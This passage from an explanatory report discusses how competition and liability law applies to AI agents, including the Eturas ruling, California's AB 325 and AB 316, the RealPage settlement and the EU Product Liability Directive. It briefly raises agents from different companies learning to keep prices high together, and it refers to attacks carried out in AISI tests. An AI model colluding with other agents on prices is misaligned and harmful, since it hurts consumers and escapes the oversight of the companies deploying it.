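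EU law also prohibits "concerted practices", which can fall short of an agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), an online booking system told travel agencies that it was capping their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. Sending the message was not enough by itself to prove that they knew. A company that reads its agent's messages, finds a price agreement and does nothing would therefore be in a weak position. A company that never reads them might be harder to hold liable, which could discourage companies from monitoring their agents.

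The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, much like an employee, and the firm can't escape liability by blaming the software. This helps establish who is responsible for a concerted practice, but someone still has to show that the practice took place.

Recent US rules and cases mostly concern competitors that share a pricing program. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using such a program as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business into adopting the program's prices. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed in November 2025 to settle a US government case by limiting its use of competitors' private data. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against hotel guests who had sued over shared software, holding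 that competing hotels do not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same program.

These rules don't fit separate agents that learn on their own to keep prices high. No specific rule yet covers other kinds of coordination between different companies' agents. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of NIST's first project. IMDA advises companies to test agents together, but a company can usually do that only with agents it controls. If an outside supplier owned the billing agent, the support assistant's operator would have no general right to see the billing agent's logs.

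### Deployer, developer or both

One argument for holding the deployer responsible is that the company using an agent chooses its task, tools and credentials, and decides how closely to supervise it. The model's developer can't see, for example, that a customer has left an administrator's key in a shared folder. Deployers would also have less reason to narrow an agent's access if they could pass the cost of every accident to the developer.

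But a deployer can't inspect or change how a model was trained. Anthropic's customers, for example, couldn't find out which exercises it had left out of Mythos 5's training or restore them. A developer can also correct a fault once for all of its customers, whereas each customer can protect only its own systems. However, if developers had to pay for all harm, they would also pay for harm caused by access they never granted and warnings their customers ignored.

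AISI's tests are a good argument for dividing responsibility between a model's developer and whoever runs it. AISI chose the test conditions, and Anthropic had trained the model behind most of the attacks. Better choices by either might have prevented those attacks. The division hardly matters in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI both developed and ran the models.

California already leaves room for claims against both developers and users of AI systems. Since January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or should bear only part of the blame. A victim suing for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, but need not prove intent. Many US courts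 also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could exclude much of the cost of investigating a break-in.

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and not for damage to data used for professional purposes, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.
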